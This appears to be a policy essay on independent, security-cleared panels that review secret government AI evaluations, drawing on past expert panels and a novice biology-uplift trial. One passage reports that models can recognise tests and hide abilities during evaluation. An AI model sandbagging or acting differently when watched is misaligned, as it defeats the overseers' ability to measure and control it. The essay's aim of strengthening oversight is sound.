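| Bioterrorism risk, 2008 | The National Academies | Briefings, then the secret assessment | Calculations only | A full report, and the department's rebuttal | Homeland Security, which had the draft for about eight months before publication |
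| Bird flu papers, 2012 | The health secretary | Both papers, and an intelligence summary without its evidence | No | Six pages, with votes and reasons | The government |
| Havana syndrome, 2022 | Intelligence leaders | More than 1,000 secret documents, with interviews | None reported | A summary | The intelligence agencies |

| Panel | Use | Acceptance | Later correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash | Semi-official position, though President Carter seems not to have relied on it | Most laboratory analysts and the DIA rejected it | Probably wrong |
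| Beam weapons | Unclear | The SDI office praised the technical chapters but disputed the conclusions | Right about deployment, wrong on several figures |
| SKIPJACK | The government approved the standard, probably as already planned | Critics remained opposed | No shortcut attack on the full cipher by 2005, but too confident about exhaustive search |
| Nuclear testing | The president chose a zero-yield treaty a week after the release | Academies committees broadly agreed, but several conservatives did not | No sign of error, though only nuclear tests could settle it |
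| Bioterrorism risk | The department fixed a formula but kept its method | The department and some outside experts defended the method | One error confirmed, rankings untestable |
| Bird flu papers | The government followed the advice | A third of the board opposed publishing one paper | Unresolved |
| Havana syndrome | Unclear | Most of the agencies doubted that an adversary was responsible | Unresolved |

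No panel did well on all three tests. JASON and the 1987 physicists' panel came closest. Someone other than the sponsor chose the members of both, and both included people with long experience of the secret work. The physicists also published numbers that others could recalculate, so their critics had to argue about beam widths and pulse energies. Critics of the SKIPJACK review, which gave them nothing to recalculate, argued about the reviewers.

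The bioterrorism committee and the SKIPJACK panel don't fit this pattern. The committee's critique was independent and detailed, but its sponsor kept the method anyway. The government picked the SKIPJACK reviewers, and they relied heavily on NSA's briefings, but they were right that the cipher had no easy shortcut.

Sponsors may have used the verdicts that were convenient and not the others. JASON's advice suited the Energy Department's headquarters and the SKIPJACK findings suited the White House, but the bioterrorism committee gave its sponsor the least welcome advice.

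These cases can suggest what to try, but they prove very little. They are well known partly because they were disputed, and a panel that quietly corrected a secret project may have left no public trace. The cases also overlap, since Richard Garwin served on both the Vela and JASON panels. Only three of the verdicts can be checked against substantial later evidence, and one of those was probably wrong. A feature found in just one of those three panels would have a one in three chance of being in the mistaken one by luck alone.

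### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could check its conclusions by testing the same version of a model again with new questions. This would be a large advantage over JASON, which could not explode a warhead to check its conclusions.

Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of an agency's secret hacking tasks. The panel writes 50 new tasks, and the model solves half of them. The new tasks might be easier, so the panel also runs an older model on both sets, and it solves 20 per cent of each. The two sets are therefore probably about equally hard, and a problem such as a broken tool or a poor prompt may have lowered the new model's score on the agency's test. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the panel would know to check that test for such problems.

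Retesting cannot expose every mistake. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour. A model that hides an ability during the official test may also hide it during the panel's retest.

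Delay is a bigger problem. A new panel would probably wait eight months for Top Secret clearances, and a classification dispute as long as those over beam weapons and bioterrorism would add about eight more. By then the company may have replaced the model. The panel could instead review the testing method: how the agency writes tasks, draws out a model's abilities, scores the results and sets its threshold. A fault in the method affects every model tested with it, so the panel's findings would stay useful longer than a verdict on one model.

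Finding independent members would also be hard. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. Reporting standards can also share authors with the studies they are used to judge. Luca Righetti is the corresponding author of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and a senior author of the largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices. This is no sign of wrongdoing, but a panel that used STREAM to judge the trial would be relying on his judgement twice.

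A classified review would also lose foreign experts, because American agencies normally give clearances only to citizens. Unclassified work can face a similar barrier. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, testers skip a comparison with human experts because export controls would have restricted whom they could recruit, and the approvals would have taken six to twelve months. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let AI institutes in several countries host confidential reviews of company secrets, choosing the host for its expertise rather than its location. That would not help with files that one government has classified.

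Cleared members would still need contracts with the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone who reviews several developers could unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. It suggests limiting what reviewers take off the premises and making them wait before they work for a competitor. The contracts also need to separate trade secrets from national security secrets. Otherwise an agency could remove an embarrassing passage by claiming to protect a company's trade secrets, or a company could remove one by citing national security.

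### Members and money

A sponsor could keep a standing panel or assemble a new one for each review. Standing members already hold clearances and can compare each result with earlier ones. They may also keep their need to know, which Garwin lost when the Vela panel finished its work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that reviewers inside AI companies work continuously and report in detail at least every quarter, because the models and the systems around them change quickly.

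Reviewers on a standing panel who work beside the same testers for years may become reluctant to challenge them. The panel can also become inactive if officials stop giving it work, as largely happened to the biosecurity board. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people with fixed three-year terms, which would limit familiarity but also experience. In a larger pool of cleared experts, with a few assigned to each review, members would take longer to grow too familiar with the testers, and the pool could still staff a review if some members had conflicts of interest.

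There is a practical reason to let the sponsor choose the members, since it knows which skills the work requires. But if it does, critics will suspect that it chose people likely to agree with it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit only staff of national AI institutes and academics without ties to the developers. Members would have to step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the previous five years.

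That rule might exclude many of the people who best know how to bring out a model's abilities. It would also admit institute staff who had run similar tests with the agency under review. An outside body such as the National Academies could choose voting members without close ties and let specialists with such ties advise them without a vote. The panel's report would name these specialists and their employers.

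Funding from the agency under review is the simplest to arrange but gives that agency leverage over the panel, as JASON's dependence on NNSA showed. Foundations could pay, as they did for the beam weapons study, but they may lose interest after one report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of associations of steam-boiler owners, as a model for independent assessors. A compulsory levy on all large AI developers would apply a similar idea, and no single company could punish the panel by withholding its fee. The companies might still lobby together for cheaper and gentler reviews. Congress could fund a panel directly, which would protect it from the agency but not from a hostile appropriations committee.

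### The question, the files and the power to test

A narrow question is quicker to answer and keeps the panel within its expertise, but it can also direct attention away from the weakest part of a system, as the focus on the SKIPJACK cipher did. The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA director both set and apply the cyber threshold, with nobody outside to catch errors. A panel allowed to check only whether NSA had applied the threshold correctly could not report that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

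Setting the threshold is partly a policy question, because someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The panel could leave that decision to officials and examine the technical part, for example by describing what a model just below the threshold can do. If such a model can break into a well-defended company, the public may want to know that models below the threshold can still do harm.

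The panel also needs some control over which files it sees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want company reviewers to receive anything they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. An agency could follow the same rule. It will sometimes have good grounds for refusing, such as protecting an intelligence source, but the panel could publish the number of refusals and state whether any weakened its conclusions. This rule would not have helped the Vela panel with evidence that the Navy had not finished writing up, so a panel also needs the power to reopen its verdict.

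Panel members who can run tests depend less on other people's descriptions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the outside reviewers investigating the Hugging Face break-in could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data themselves. The reviewers also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

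The argument against giving a panel this power is that it would need secure computers, technical staff and access to a valuable model, and its own tests could contain mistakes. Checking a sample of transcripts would reduce the burden. If testers had misrecorded one run in ten, reviewers who read 30 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error, assuming they recognised the errors they read. If testers had misrecorded one run in fifty, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. A small panel can catch common faults by reading a small sample, but to find rare ones it needs a much larger sample or a good guess about where to look.

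### Dissent, deadlines and later disclosure

Officials may prefer a unanimous report because it is easier to act on and gives opponents no dissent to quote out of context. Panel members may also reach a better answer if they have to persuade one another. But a consensus report can hide serious doubt behind vague wording, as one senator accused JASON of doing. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to disclose notable disagreements about what results mean. In their invented example, three members of an eight-person safety team dissent, for different reasons, and an outside panel then splits two to one. Readers learn more from these counts than from the verdict alone, and publishing them reveals nothing dangerous.

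A panel could publish its vote and the reasons on each side, keeping any secret details in the classified annex. It would have to decide whether to name the members behind each position. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends naming the people who approve a decision to withhold research, so that responsibility does not rest with an anonymous institution. Naming members makes them answerable but may expose them to harassment or the attention of foreign intelligence services. Publishing the list of members and the vote totals, but not how each member voted, would reduce that risk.

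A deadline for classification review would prevent an agency from delaying a report until it is no longer useful. Thirty days would match the longest period the government may hold a model under the executive order. The deadline would be hard to enforce, because information stays classified even if an official misses the date, and a rushed official may remove more text. Before the review begins, the panel and the agency could agree on the wording of possible short verdicts, such as "the evidence supports the agency's conclusion", "the evidence is too weak to support it" or "the evidence contradicts it". If the deadline passed, the panel could publish one of those sentences while the argument over the full text continued.

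Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose letting companies redact sensitive information while reviewers keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The same rule would have separated Homeland Security's scientific objections to the bioterrorism study from its security review. Officials could still publish a rebuttal, and often should, because the department was right about some of the committee's mistakes.

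A date for later disclosure gives panel members a reason to be careful, because outsiders will eventually compare the verdict with the evidence. The SKIPJACK panel faced this check after only five years. Classified documents without an earlier date usually stay classified for ten years, which is a long time in AI. But some secrets, such as a method of growing a pathogen, stay dangerous even after the company retires the model that revealed them.

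The panel could set different release dates for different material. Scores and model settings might come out after a year or two, hacking tasks once the affected software is fixed, and biological protocols perhaps never. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a public log that lists the types of material withheld, who signed the decision and when it must be reconsidered. If anyone contests the decision, a second committee reviews it, and at least half of that committee's members must have played no part in the original decision.

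### A public trial treated as if it were secret

Evidence about AI help for laboratory novices can show how this would work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the Boston area. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

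Four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Suppose a government agency had run this trial in secret, announced only that AI gave "no significant uplift", and asked a cleared panel to check the claim.

STREAM can serve as the panel's checklist. Its criteria fall into the six groups in the table. A report scores one point, half a point or zero on each criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every one.

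| STREAM group | What the panel would need to see | What it could release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The dangerous task the trial imitates, and how the two differ | That novices attempted steps used in making a virus, with a harmless substitute |
| Test construction and scoring | Instructions, pass marks and dated records of any changes | The number of tasks, and whether anyone changed a pass mark after seeing the results |
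| Elicitation | Model versions, safeguards, training and transcripts | That safety classifiers were off and volunteers had four hours of training in using AI |
| Model performance | Each volunteer's results, including those who left early | 4 successes among 77, with the uncertainty |
| Baseline | The internet group's results, and any use of AI | 5 successes among 76, and that four people reported occasional AI use |
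| Interpretation | The analysis plan, internal disagreements and what would have changed the conclusion | The panel's verdict, its vote and the models it applies to |

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for sets of questions given to a model, and they caution that it does not cover everything a trial with human volunteers should report. For such trials, they suggest borrowing rules from medicine, where researchers register their plans in advance and account for everyone who drops out. The panel would need to check both in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Twenty-five volunteers left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not completing the work.

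The testers also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended but before they learned which volunteers had used AI. They gave a practical reason for the change. In a secret trial, only dated records could show a panel that the testers had not changed the mark to get the result they wanted.

The panel would then find that the trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved much harder, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the researchers estimated, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12.3 per cent.

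The volunteers' partial progress also suggests some benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI lowering the chance of success, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it.

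"No significant uplift" is therefore true of the trial's main result but misleading on its own. Many readers would take it to mean that AI gives novices no help, whereas the trial could not rule out substantial help. Releasing only the estimate of 1.4 would mislead people in the other direction, because Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial and the interval includes no effect. A fair public statement might read:

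In a trial of AI models from mid-2025, about 6 per cent of novices completed the core laboratory work, with little difference between those with and without AI. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. Novices with AI got further at most stages. The result may not hold for newer models or better-trained users.

None of this would help anyone make a virus. If the trial had used a dangerous pathogen, the panel would need to think more carefully about releasing the names of the 22 stages, because they could show where novices get stuck and which obstacles AI removes. The panel could release the number of stages without their names. It should also state that the trial did not test whether volunteers could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry one piece of work through from beginning to end.

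The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source. A panel with the transcripts could judge whether a newer model had fixed the sequence errors, which would be a reason to repeat the trial. The companies released two more models before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues did not publish until February 2026, six months after the last session.

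In the real case, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorised publication. The trial's two funders, one of them the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The board's decision suggests that an agency could release most of the numbers from a similar trial, although the agency's trial might involve a more dangerous task.

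If an agency refused to let even a confidential panel see the evidence for a claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues would allow the claim only as background, not to argue that a model was safe to release. Their proposal concerns conference papers, and a government may have to act on evidence it cannot share. Even so, the public would have good reason to give such a claim little weight.

### Does a panel only move the trust?

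A sceptic can object that readers who do not trust the testers now have to trust the reviewers, who are just as hard to check. This is partly true, because outside readers could not confirm that the panel had read the transcripts or that the released figures matched the secret ones.

A panel can reduce mistakes if its reviewers have different interests from the testers and work from the original evidence. Suppose testers leave a serious fault in one evaluation out of five, and a panel catches half of those faults. One evaluation in ten would then still have a serious fault. If the panel only hears a briefing from the same testers, who missed the faults themselves, the figure would stay close to one in five. A panel can describe how it worked without revealing what it saw, so readers can ask which of these situations applies.

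Other methods reduce the need for trust. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign the volunteers using numbers from a public random stream, drawn at pre-registered times, so that others could check the assignment for tampering. Similarly, testers in a secret evaluation could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their results, a short code calculated from the file, on the day they finished. The code would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but when the government later released the file, anyone could confirm that it had not been altered.

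An outside body could also test the panel by planting ten known faults in a set of practice files and publishing how many the reviewers found. Finding eight would be better grounds for trusting the reviewers than their titles or clearances. The planted faults would have to resemble the testers' real mistakes, which is difficult when nobody knows what those are.

For an important decision, the government could appoint a second panel. The two panels might disagree, as the groups in the Vela and Havana episodes did, but the public would then see how uncertain the evidence was.

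These measures fail if the sponsor chooses the members, selects the files and edits the report. Readers must then still trust the sponsor, and the panel may lend its reputation to a weak result. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion article, notes that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. Its author also suspects that officials have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If he is right, a panel's most useful finding might be that the secret benchmark cannot yet support a verdict on any model, and the panel's terms of reference should allow it to publish that finding.
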